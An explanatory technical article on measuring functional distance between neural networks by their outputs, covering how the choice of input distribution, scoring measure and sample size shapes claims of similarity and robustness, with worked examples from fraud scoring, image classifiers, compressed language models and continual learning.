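# Measuring the distance between neural networks by their outputs, and how the choice of inputs decides what counts as robust

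## Comparing two networks by what they output

The functional distance between two neural networks measures how much their outputs differ when both receive the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, lists uses from checking how well a small network imitates a large one to choosing networks for an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined. Many of these measures need only black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs.

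The distance between two networks depends partly on the choice of inputs. These usually come from a chosen probability distribution, called the base distribution and written P. Disagreements on inputs that P often produces weigh heavily in the average, while those on inputs that turn up once in a million draws barely change it. Disagreements on inputs that P never produces have no effect. Two networks can therefore be close on one distribution and far apart on another, which matters when someone cites a small distance as evidence that a network is robust.

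A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and returns one or more numbers, such as a score for each possible label. It computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases. After training, the same input always gives the same output, so the network is a mathematical function, and f(x) denotes its output on input x. *Black Boxes, White Noise* (2023) distinguishes the function, which its inputs and outputs describe completely, from the model, which is one implementation of it.

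### Why the weights mislead

Many different lists of weights produce the same function, so we compare two networks by their outputs. Comparing their weights would be simpler, since the Euclidean distance between two lists takes one line of code, but it can give a large distance between networks that behave identically.

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units (units between the input and the output). The first computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output is 2·max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −x). The network's weights are (1, −1, 2, 3), where the first two lead into the hidden units and the last two lead out. Swapping the hidden units, each with its own outgoing weight, changes the list to (−1, 1, 3, 2), which is a Euclidean distance of about 3.16 from the original. The output becomes 3·max(0, −x) + 2·max(0, x), which is the same sum in a different order.

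*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves the general case in one line, by noting that reordering the terms of a sum does not change the sum. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of d units has d! orderings, so a layer of ten units allows 3,628,800 lists of weights for the same function.

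ReLU units, which compute max(0, ·), permit a second change that preserves the network's output. One can multiply a unit's incoming weights and any bias by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant. In the example, (1000, −1, 0.002, 3) computes exactly the same function as (1, −1, 2, 3), although the two lists are about 999 apart, and larger constants can make this distance as large as we like. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove that reordering and rescaling, alone or combined, are the only output-preserving changes within a broad class of smooth maps that apply to every setting of the weights.

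Networks with similar weights can also behave differently, so comparing weights can mislead even after the units are lined up and their scales fixed. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification*, give a toy example with three versions of a six-parameter network that sorts points in a plane into two classes. The first version's weights are 0.283 away from the second's and 3.959 away from the third's. Yet on points from a bell-shaped distribution inside a square, the first version disagrees with the second about 85 per cent of the time and with the third only about 14 per cent. A label depends only on which output score is higher, so where the two scores are nearly equal, a slight change in weights can change the label.

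A hand-built network with six parameters doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) trained an image classifier three times, from three random sets of starting weights, on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The weights started far apart and moved further apart, but the functions started out nearly the same, changed in much the same way early in training, and separated only late. For most of training, the passes through the data that changed the weights more tended to change the outputs less. When measured from the starting point, the distances in weights and in function rose together, though the ratio between them drifted as training went on.

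Weight distance is useful during training. Bernstein et al. (2020), in *On the Distance Between Two Neural Networks and the Stability of Learning*, relate it to the point at which the gradient breaks down, and use this to derive a learning rule that seems to need little tuning. But weight distance is a poor proxy for whether two trained networks behave alike, and their outputs can be compared directly.

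### The distance d_P and its blind spot

Let f and g be two networks that each return a single number. The functional distance between them under P is

d_P(f,g) = E_{x∼P} |f(x) − g(x)|

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all inputs x that P can produce, each weighted by its probability. One takes an input from P, runs both networks on it, notes the size of the gap between the outputs, and averages. Some versions square the gap, or compare labels or probabilities, but P enters all of them in the same way.

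It is impossible to test every input, so in practice one draws N inputs from P and averages the N gaps. Benjamin and colleagues, who used the squared gap, found that a few hundred examples brought the estimate within a few per cent of the value it converges to. They also specify that the inputs are drawn from the data rather than evenly from everything the network could accept. This makes a large difference for images, because nearly every possible grid of pixels is noise that no camera would record.

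The absolute value in the formula keeps positive and negative differences from cancelling. Suppose g exceeds f by 1 on half of the inputs and falls below it by 1 on the other half. The signed differences average to 0 even though the networks disagree on every input, whereas the absolute differences average to 1.

In most respects d_P behaves as a distance should. It is never negative. It is symmetric, d_P(f,g) = d_P(g,f), because |f(x) − g(x)| = |g(x) − f(x)| at every input. It also obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

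d_P(f,h) ≤ d_P(f,g) + d_P(g,h)

for any third network h. To see why, write f(x) − h(x) as the sum of f(x) − g(x) and g(x) − h(x). The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so the inequality holds at each single input, and averaging over P preserves it. If a compressed copy of a network lies within 0.02 of the original, and a further copy lies within 0.03 of the first copy, then the further copy lies within 0.05 of the original. This works only if all three figures use the same P.

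What d_P lacks is the rule that zero distance means identity. An average of non-negative gaps is zero exactly when the gap is zero with probability one, and this leaves the two networks free to differ wherever P has no probability. The region to which P gives positive probability is called its support. Let P spread its inputs evenly between 0 and 1, and let

f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 50·max(0, x − 1).

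The second term of g is a single ReLU unit that stays at zero until x passes 1. P produces no inputs above 1, so d_P(f,g) = 0, and f and g give identical outputs on any sample from P, however large. At x = 2, f outputs 2 and g outputs 52. If inputs are drawn uniformly from 0 to 2 instead, the distance between the networks is 12.5.

A pseudometric satisfies the other rules for a metric but can be zero for different objects. The standard fix is to group all networks at distance zero from one another and measure distances between the groups. Wu and colleagues do this for the disagreement rate, the probability that two classifiers give different labels to the same input, and prove that the result is a true metric. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) does the same for networks whose responses are partly random, treating two networks as equivalent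 if they match, up to a permitted transformation, at every input in the support of the chosen distribution. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) mention this grouping for spaces of integrable functions only in a parenthesis, "up to equivalence classes".

Grouping networks this way satisfies the mathematics, but two networks in the same group can still differ without limit outside the support. This can matter even to someone who cares only about realistic inputs. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, study methods that explain a prediction by removing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. Some of these methods replace the removed parts with a fixed value or with material from unrelated examples, and the resulting input may resemble nothing in the data. Two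 models that agree on every realistic input can then receive different explanations. Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish the largest difference between two models over the support of the data from the largest difference over all inputs.

### A rare large difference against a small one everywhere

Inputs outside the support are the extreme case. The more common trouble comes from inputs that P does produce, but seldom.

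Suppose f scores card payments for fraud on a scale from 0 to 1, and two engineers each offer a replacement for it. Here f is the reference model, the network (or ideal function) from which one measures the distance of the others. Network g equals f except on one rare kind of payment, which has probability 0.001 under P. On that kind its score differs from f's by 1, the full width of the scale. Network h differs from f by 0.01 on every payment. Then

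d_P(f,g) = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001

d_P(f,h) = 0.01

and g looks ten times closer to f than h does. Now let Q be a distribution under which the rare kind makes up half of all payments, perhaps because criminals have discovered it. The same calculation gives d_Q(f,g) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, while d_Q(f,h) is still 0.01. The order has reversed, and h is now fifty times closer.

| | Distance from f under P | Distance from f under Q |
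|---|---|---|
| g (differs by 1 on the rare kind only) | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| h (differs by 0.01 everywhere) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A less drastic shift than Q is enough to reverse the order. If the rare kind of payment has probability p, then g is at distance p from f, while h stays at distance 0.01. So g becomes farther from f than h once p exceeds 0.01, or one payment in a hundred. Bounds can limit how far d_Q exceeds d_P, but they depend on how much likelier some inputs are under Q than under P. Here that factor is 500, and g's distance from f grew by the same factor.

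Both rankings are valid. If payments continue to follow P, and the harm from a wrong score is proportional to the size of the error, g is the better replacement. But the figure of 0.001 depends on P as well as on f and g.

A distance estimated from a sample can also miss rare differences. A sample of 300 payments from P has about a 74 per cent chance of containing none of the rare kind, in which case the measured distance between f and g is exactly zero. A few hundred examples were enough for Benjamin and colleagues, presumably because their networks differed on ordinary images. That many would be far too few to find a trigger, a rare input on which a network behaves differently from a reference model that it otherwise matches.

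Changing the input distribution does not always change how pairs of networks rank by disagreement. In the toy case from Wu and colleagues, replacing the bell-shaped distribution with a uniform one over the square raises the disagreement between the first and second versions from about 85 to 91 per cent and lowers that between the first and third from about 14 to 8 per cent, so the ranking stays the same. Whether a ranking survives such a change depends on where in the input space the networks differ, and the average under P does not show this.

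### Robustness, and the question of which inputs

Robustness has several meanings in machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary based on an expert survey, covers robustness to conditions ranging from natural shifts in the data to deliberate attacks. In each case, robustness means that performance deviates as little as possible. In terms of distance, a network is robust if its outputs stay close to those of a reference model, or to its own earlier outputs, when the inputs change.

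With a reference model f, this means that d_Q(f,g) stays small when another distribution Q replaces P, a change called a distribution shift. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) defines the term more narrowly, as a change in the inputs that leaves the correct outputs unchanged, such as adding fog to a photograph of a dog. d_P depends on the correct outputs only if f is the ideal function that always returns them, in which case the distance from f to g is g's error. Wu and colleagues point out that the disagreement rate between a classifier and the true labelling is the classifier's generalization error, the rate at which it mislabels new inputs.

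Comparing a network with its own earlier answers fits the same formula. Let T be some alteration of the input, such as added blur. The expected size of g(T(x)) − g(x) is then the distance under P between g and a second network that applies T and then g. The earlier answers may also come from before a round of retraining. Benjamin and colleagues trained one network on eight digit-recognition tasks in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently, which normally makes a network get worse at the first task as it learns the later ones. They kept 1,024 examples from past tasks, together with the network's outputs on them at the time, and penalised any drift from those outputs. This preserved performance on the first task better than retraining on the same stored examples. The reference model was the network's own past state and the base distribution was the 1,024 stored images, so the penalty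 did not directly restrain the network's outputs on any other input.

Any claim that two networks behave alike depends on the inputs used to compare them, and it is easy to accidentally choose inputs that make the networks look more similar than they are. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high similarity on one set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy to classify. They also note that inputs from outside the usual distribution tend to amplify the differences between models.

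One answer is to use the inputs that the networks will receive in use, since a difference that never arises there does no harm. A second is to search for the worst case, which is the largest output difference over a stated set of inputs. *Competing with sampling*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, an AI alignment non-profit, describes a similar training scheme that tunes the input distribution to make the expected rate of catastrophe as high as possible. A third is to fix several distributions in advance, each unlike the training data in some known way, and require the outputs to be close on all of them. A fourth is that no choice of inputs is enough, because networks can compute matching outputs in different ways, so one has to examine their internal computations as well.

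## Which measure of output difference to use

The choice of P settles which inputs count, but not how to score the gap between two outputs. The scoring rule can reverse a ranking too. Instead of averaging the absolute differences, one can square them, average the squares and take the root, which gives the root mean square distance:

r_P(f,g) = √( E_{x∼P} (f(x) − g(x))² )

For g (off by 1 on one payment in a thousand) and h (off by 0.01 on all of them) in the fraud example, this gives

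r_P(f,g) = √(0.001 × 1²) ≈ 0.032

r_P(f,h) = √(0.01²) = 0.01

and h is about three times closer to f than g is. By the absolute difference g was ten times closer, and neither the networks nor P have changed.

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. A single gap of 1 counts as much as 100 gaps of 0.01 under the absolute difference, and as much as 10,000 under the square. Higher powers give large gaps even more weight. If one averages the kth power of the gap and takes the kth root, g and h have the same distance at k = 1.5, and as k grows, g's distance rises towards 1, its worst-case distance over the support of P.

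It is worth computing both d_P and r_P because a high ratio r_P/d_P is an easily computed sign that a few inputs account for most of the distance, provided the sample contains some of them. r_P is never smaller than d_P, and the two are equal only when the gap has the same size on practically every input. The ratio is 1 for h and about 32 for g.

### Labels and scores

Many networks end in a decision, and then one may care only whether the decision changes. The disagreement rate is

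D_P(f,g) = Pr_{x∼P}( f and g give x different labels )

Suppose the bank blocks every payment that scores 0.5 or more. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 differ by only 0.02 but lead to opposite decisions, while scores of 0.51 and 0.99 differ by 0.48 and the bank blocks the payment either way. A network could therefore disagree with f on every payment when the distance d_P is 0.02, or agree with f on every payment when it is 0.48. If the bank raises its threshold to 0.6, the first two scores lead to the same decision and the other two lead to opposite decisions, so the disagreement rate also depends on a threshold that may not be part of either network.

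Comparing accuracies is cruder still, because gains and losses cancel. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) examined quantized language models, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Most kept their accuracy within 1 per cent of the original, yet nearly all the rounding schemes changed a significant share of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Accuracy does limit disagreement, though. If f and g have error rates e_f and e_g, their disagreement rate must lie between |e_f − e_g| and e_f + e_g (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1). Two very accurate classifiers cannot disagree often, however differently they work. Klabunde and colleagues describe two corrections for this. The error-corrected disagreement is D_P(f,g)/e_f, and the min-max version locates the observed rate within its possible range:

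(D_P(f,g) − |e_f − e_g|) / (min(e_f + e_g, 1) − |e_f − e_g|)

If f has an error rate of 5 per cent, g has an error rate of 7 per cent, and they disagree on 6 per cent of inputs, the first correction gives 1.2 when dividing by f's error rate and 0.86 when dividing by g's, so it is not symmetric. The second gives (6 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.4 in either order. Neither correction works if f is the ideal function, because both then divide by zero.

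Classifiers can also agree by chance. If two filters each block a random 1 per cent of payments, independently of each other, they agree on 98.02 per cent of payments. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with 1 − D_P(f,g)/(1 − p_e), where p_e is the agreement rate expected from independent classifiers that use each label as often as f and g do. The two filters score 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

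### Probabilities, logits and scale

A distance in scores depends on the units. If the bank records its scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, d_P and r_P both grow a hundredfold, while the disagreement rate stays the same as long as the threshold moves from 0.5 to 50. A distance of 0.01 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of the outputs.

For classifiers, the measured difference also depends on whether logits or probabilities are compared. A classifier usually computes a logit, an unbounded score, for each label and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the logit gap m, the difference between the two logits, and the favoured label gets probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Logit gaps of 5 and 10 give probabilities of 0.9933 and 0.99995, which differ by less than 0.01. Gaps of 0 and 0.4 are much closer together,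 but they give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.599, which differ by about 0.1.

Probabilities are the natural choice if someone acts on them directly. Logits show more when rare errors do serious harm. In the first pair, for example, the two networks' probabilities for the other label differ by a factor of about 150. But adding 3 to every logit of a network changes none of its probabilities, so the comparison should use the gaps between each network's own logits, or subtract each network's average logit first.

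KL divergence compares probabilities by their ratios. With f_c(x) for the probability that f gives to label c,

KL_P(f‖g) = E_{x∼P} Σ_c f_c(x) · log( f_c(x) / g_c(x) )

KL divergence depends on the order of the networks. If f gives two labels probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and g gives them 0.99 and 0.01, then KL from f to g is 1.61 and from g to f only 0.64 (with natural logarithms). KL from f to g is infinite if g gives zero probability to a label that f gives a positive probability. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by measuring KL from each network to the average of the two and averaging the results. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, is simpler. With two labels it equals |f(x) − g(x)|, so its average over P is d_P.

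KL is also prone to rounding errors when networks are very close. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that rounding in 16-bit arithmetic made PyTorch's standard function return a negative average KL, which is mathematically impossible, for 24 of the 28 layers in one comparison. It also put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order.

| Measure | Output needed | Correct labels needed | What it leaves out |
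|---|---|---|---|
| Expected absolute difference | Scores | No | Whether a few large gaps or many small ones make up the total |
| Root mean square difference | Scores | No | Whether a gap changes a decision |
| Disagreement rate | Labels | No | Confidence, and how far accuracy limits the rate |
| Disagreement corrected for error rates | Labels | Yes | Confidence |
| Cohen's kappa | Labels | No | Confidence, and which network is right |
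| KL divergence | All probabilities | No | How g divides probability among labels that f rules out |

All of these measures need only black-box access, but many commercial services return a label or text without probabilities, so KL divergence can't be computed for them. Klabunde and colleagues recommend using several measures together, including ones that correct for error rates and chance.

### Whole distributions of outputs

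Training the same network twice with different random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the data, produces two different functions. In *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) examined how typical one such network is of its training procedure. They trained small classifiers to tell vehicles from animals on 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, varying only the seed. For each network, they collected the logit gaps on test pictures and compared their distribution with the average distribution from 100 other networks.

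The classical way to do this is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each network, it plots the share of pictures whose logit gap falls below each value, then takes the largest vertical distance between the two curves. With large samples, even trivial differences fail the test. Banerjee and colleagues therefore measured the trimming level, the smallest share of a network's results that one must discount for the rest to pass.

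Nine of their networks had nearly the same accuracy, between 91.1 and 91.8 per cent. Seven needed trimming of less than 3 per cent. The other two needed 13 and 20 per cent, and these two disagreed most often with the combined prediction of all the candidates. Pairs of networks that both had low trimming levels disagreed on at most 591 pictures, compared with a maximum of 1,184 among all pairs. But low disagreement did not guarantee low trimming levels, since some pairs with low disagreement included a network with a high trimming level. An earlier paper by the group, *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023), describes a network that matched another in accuracy and disagreement but was unsure of more pictures. It suggests that such a network may be easier to attack, but does not test this.

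Comparing output distributions ignores which input produced which output. For example, let P be uniform between 0 and 1, and let f(x) = x and g(x) = 1 − x. Both networks' outputs are also uniform between 0 and 1, so their output distributions are identical. But d_P(f,g) = 0.5, and at a threshold of 0.5 the two networks disagree on practically every input. Accurate classifiers cannot differ this much, but a comparison of distributions should still be used alongside d_P rather than in place of it.

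### Language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software then usually draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats.

The most direct comparison is to run two models on the same texts and compare their next-token probabilities at each position. P is then a distribution over beginnings of texts. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) did this for 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, and measured how often the most likely token changed. Total variation predicted this rate well without any fitting. The ratio of the rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95 per cent of the copies. The prediction was less accurate on computer code, where the ratio fell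 below one for two models added later.

KL predicts changed tokens less directly than total variation does. If an alteration shifts the logits by a small amount ε, the gap between the two most likely tokens changes in proportion to ε, but KL grows in proportion to ε². The number of changed tokens therefore scales with the square root of KL, and averaging KL over tokens before taking the root can mislead. Suppose one altered model has a KL of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens, and another has a KL of 1 at a single token and 0 at the rest. Both average 0.01, but the second can change at most one token, while the first may change several. When Felicio compared compressed models across different base models and texts, the model that changed more tokens had the lower KL in 11 per cent of cases and the lower total variation in 1 per cent.

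Neither measure shows whether the changes are improvements. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) measured KL and test scores for 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another. Across all versions, higher KL went with lower scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the originals, the ones people would choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither differed significantly from zero. If compression corrects 30 of a model's 1,000 answers and makes 30 others wrong, the score stays the same, but KL reflects all 60 changes. The researchers work for ByteShape, which makes one of the compressed models they tested, so they have a stake in the result, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic in the example.

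Some tests use only the probabilities of a few permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proves that grouping tokens into answers this way never increases the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the grouped figure can understate or miss a difference between the models.

One can also compare the probabilities of whole responses. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including its end marker, so small differences compound. If one model assigns each of 200 tokens 1.01 times the probability that another does, it assigns the whole response about 7.3 times the probability. KL over whole responses equals the expected sum of the next-token KLs along responses drawn from the first model. This sum tends to grow with response length, while a per-token average does not, so the two figures are not comparable.

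Computing the whole-response KL exactly would require summing over infinitely many responses. The usual estimate averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities over responses drawn from the first model. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that this estimate is noisy and can even be negative. They propose drawing responses the same way but computing the next-token KL exactly at each position and adding these values up. They compared a small model before and after it was trained to write positive film reviews. Both methods gave 6.76 on average, and the new one cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with one response per prompt. A popular alternative gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. It did worse because of rare responses, often negative reviews, that the original model was far more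 likely than the trained one to produce.

### Separating sampling noise from a difference between models

When a service returns only text, one has to compare samples of that text. A separate network can turn each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. One can then compare the two models' average embeddings. This misses any difference that the embedding doesn't record, and changing a digit in a bank transfer may barely change the embedding.

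Sampled responses can differ even when the models are identical, so the raw disagreement rate can be the same for an exact copy and a very different model. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question half the time and "no" the other half. Its answers differ from those of an exact copy in half of all pairs. If a second model answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time, its answers match the first model's with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so they also differ in half of all pairs.

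Maximum mean discrepancy fixes this by comparing each model's responses with one another as well as with the other model's. It adds the average similarity within each model and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, the exact copy scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The second model matches itself with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so it scores 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

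Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) used this method to check whether companies selling access to Meta's Llama models serve the models Meta released. They scored similarity by the number of positions at which two responses match. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, they repeatedly drew both sets of responses from the same model. In trials with known alterations, such as compression, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent with about ten responses per prompt, though it was much weaker at detecting a switch to 16-bit arithmetic. Of 31 commercial services tested in summer 2024, 11 failed. They also computed the distance between every pair of 13 models and found that models from the same family were close together, which is a first step towards a map of language models.

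Someone who controls the sampling can remove most of the noise. *DiFR* (2025) describes giving both models the same random seed, which makes generation nearly deterministic. Comparing next-token probabilities directly also avoids the noise from sampling responses, but not the noise from testing a limited number of prompts.

### How many inputs to test

The average gap over n inputs drawn from P is only an estimate of d_P. If every difference lies between 0 and 1 and the inputs are independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of a large error. The probability that the estimate misses d_P by t or more is at most 2·e^(−2nt²). To be within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, set t = 0.01 and require the bound to be at most 0.05:

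n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

The few hundred examples that Benjamin and colleagues needed reflect how quickly their own estimates settled, and carry no such guarantee.

18,400 samples are not enough to guarantee detecting a distance of 0.001, because the margin of error is 0.01. If the estimate is 0.001, the true distance could be anything from 0 to 0.011, which is consistent with an exact copy of f, with g and with h. Shrinking the margin to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many samples, about 1.84 million, and the margin would still be as large as the distance.

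Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound for g because it holds for any pattern of differences between 0 and 1. A sample of 18,400 payments would contain about 18 of the rare kind on average, and a single non-zero gap proves that d_P is above zero. But this works only if the sample includes the rare payments, and a trigger with a probability of one in a million would most likely be absent.

The guarantee also depends on the measure. The same sample size gives the disagreement rate to within 0.01, because each comparison contributes either 0 or 1. For the root mean square distance, it gives only the mean of the squares to within 0.01, so the distance could be as large as 0.1 even when the estimate is zero. Logit differences and KL divergence have no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them only if their values are capped first.

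## The case for using the inputs a model will meet

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, each with three colour values that can take 256 levels, so a network that classifies these pictures accepts about 10^7,398 different inputs. Nearly all of them look like random noise, and nobody will ever submit one. Two networks could agree on every photograph and still be far apart under a uniform distribution, because their outputs differ on noise. That distance is useless to someone who wants to know whether users will notice a change of network. On this view, P should be the deployment distribution, which is the distribution of inputs that a network receives in use.

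Suppose g replaces f and answers N requests drawn from the deployment distribution P, and each unit of difference between their outputs does harm c, whatever the input. The expected total harm is then N·c·d_P(f,g). Rare differences get little weight because they do little harm in total. This calculation assumes that we know P and that a difference does the same harm on every input, and usually neither assumption holds fully.

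Software engineers call the distribution of inputs a program receives in use its operational profile. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the network's label. They cite a 1984 study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would take 5,000 years of everyday use to appear. A tester who hunts for those bugs has less time for the ones that users meet every day. The common bugs remain the priority even when a program is widely used. A million copies accumulate 5,000 years of use in less than two days, but the common failures multiply by the same factor as the rare ones.

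Sampling from the profile finds failures slowly, so Zhao and colleagues propose starting from inputs that are common in use and likely to be near a failure, then searching around them for natural-looking inputs that the network gets wrong. Their paper is a research plan and reports no experiments. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, a companion paper by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), divides the input space into small cells, estimates the network's error rate in each, and averages these rates, weighted by the profile. If 90 per cent of use falls in cells with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and the rest in cells with a rate of 5 per cent, the network's overall error rate in use is 0.59 per cent.

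Learning theory also puts the weight on likely inputs, since it measures a classifier's error under the data distribution. The standard guarantees assume that training and test inputs are independent draws from that same distribution. Because this error is the disagreement rate with the true labelling, the triangle inequality gives

e_g ≤ e_f + D_P(f,g)

If f mislabels 5 per cent of inputs and g disagrees with f on 2 per cent, g mislabels at most 7 per cent. Measuring the disagreement doesn't require correct labels, so a company can pay for labels once, to test f, and then check every later replacement on unlabelled inputs from its users.

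### An early measurement in neural networks

In 2018, Benjamin and colleagues argued for comparing neural networks on the inputs they will meet. Their L² distance is the root mean square distance r_P with P set to the data distribution. They trained one convolutional network, a type designed for images, on CIFAR-10 and measured how far it moved between successive weight updates, between successive epochs (full passes through the training data) and from its starting point.

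Early in training, a given change in the weights produced a larger change in the function than it did later. The ratio of functional distance to weight distance fell, then settled around epoch 60, at about the time the test error stopped improving. The function kept changing after that, even though the error was steady. Removing batch normalisation and weight decay, two common training techniques, changed some of the trends, but the ratio still varied.

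Benjamin and colleagues needed nearly 1,000 examples to estimate the distance between epochs, as a few hundred were not enough. The number needed depends on how unevenly the differences are spread over the inputs. If the standard deviation of the differences equals their average, 400 examples give a standard error of 5 per cent of that average. In the payment example, network g differs from f by 1 on one payment in a thousand, so the standard deviation is about 32 times the average, and the same precision takes about 400,000 payments.

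### Penalising the distance during training

To limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old tasks as a network learns new ones, Benjamin and colleagues add the functional distance to the quantity that training minimises:

loss on the new task + (λ/2) · r_P(f,g)

Here f is the network after training on the old task, g is the network being trained, P gives equal weight to each stored example from the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

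In their shuffled-digits test (permuted MNIST), the network had two hidden layers of 400 units and trained for ten epochs on each of the eight tasks. When trained with Adam, a standard training method, it had almost completely forgotten the first task by the end. The researchers suggest that retraining on the 1,024 stored examples helped less than the penalty because the network overfits, learning the few stored examples too closely. The stored outputs probably also carry more information, since a label gives only the right digit, while an output gives f's confidence in each of the ten.

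The functional penalty beat elastic weight consolidation but lost to synaptic intelligence. Both of these methods penalise changes to each weight in proportion to an estimate of its importance for the old task. Synaptic intelligence bases that estimate on how much the weight contributed to learning the task. Benjamin and colleagues tuned λ for their own method but used published settings for the other two, which makes the win less certain than the loss. Their method needed less memory. By their count, elastic weight consolidation stores 1,148,820 extra numbers for a network of this size, about as many as the pixels in 1,465 digit images.

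They also used the distance within a single task, following each weight update with a small correction that reduced the change in outputs on a fresh batch of examples. On CIFAR-10 the correction helped early in training but not at the end, when both methods used the same learning rate. On a task where the network read shuffled digits one pixel at a time, the method improved on both plain gradient descent and Adam.

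*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives a reason to expect a functional penalty to work. Suppose f has learned the old task perfectly, so that f(x) equals the correct output y on every input from P, and measure loss by half the mean squared error. The loss of f is zero, and after further training the loss of g is

½ · E_{x∼P} (g(x) − y)² = ½ · E_{x∼P} (g(x) − f(x))² = ½ · r_P(f,g)²

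The network's forgetting is therefore exactly half its squared distance from its former self, and it forgets nothing only if its outputs stay the same throughout the support of P. In experiments with small networks, the two sides agreed to within 2 parts in 10 million. If f still makes errors, the equality fails, because some changes correct them. (For networks that output probabilities, KL divergence is the corresponding candidate for predicting forgetting.)

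### When the old data are gone

The penalty needs old inputs, which may take up too much space or be off limits. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, replace them with a summary: the average input, the covariance (how the input values vary, alone and together) and, for each hidden unit, the share of old inputs that activated it.

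The method relies on the fact that a ReLU unit works like a gate, which passes its input on if it is positive and blocks it otherwise. The approximation assumes that each gate in g is open on exactly the inputs for which it was open in f. Let a be f's values entering a layer, Δa the difference between g's values and f's, W and b the layer's weights and biases in f, and W′ and b′ those in g. The difference after the layer's sum is

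Δs = (W′ − W)·a + W′·Δa + (b′ − b)

and each gate either passes its part of Δs to the next layer or blocks it. The method then replaces the gates with independent coin flips that come up "open" at the recorded rates. Since the average squared difference depends only on the mean and covariance of the output differences, one can compute it from the mean and covariance of the inputs, layer by layer, without looking at a single old example.

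The functions f(x) = 2·max(0, x) and g(x) = 3·max(0, x) differ by x when the unit is active. If the inputs are spread symmetrically around zero with an average square of 1, the unit is active half the time, and the estimated mean squared difference is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This equals the true value, because positive inputs account for half of the average square.

The assumption about the gates can also fail badly. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1, f(x) = max(0, x − 1) and g(x) = max(0, x − 0.5). The unit is never active in f, so its recorded activation rate and the estimated difference are both zero. In g it is active on half of the inputs, and the actual distance d_P(f,g) is 0.125. An estimate based on recorded activation rates therefore misses changes that activate a previously inactive unit.

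This did little harm to accuracy in the standard tests. On permuted MNIST, a version that stored no examples averaged 96.4 per cent over all tasks, compared with 84.0 for elastic weight consolidation and between 94.9 and 97.2 for earlier methods that store examples. On Split CIFAR-100, a harder sequence of image tasks, it reached 74.3 per cent, or 77.8 with a separate summary for each class, compared with 71.6 for elastic weight consolidation and 77.6 for the best earlier method that stores examples.

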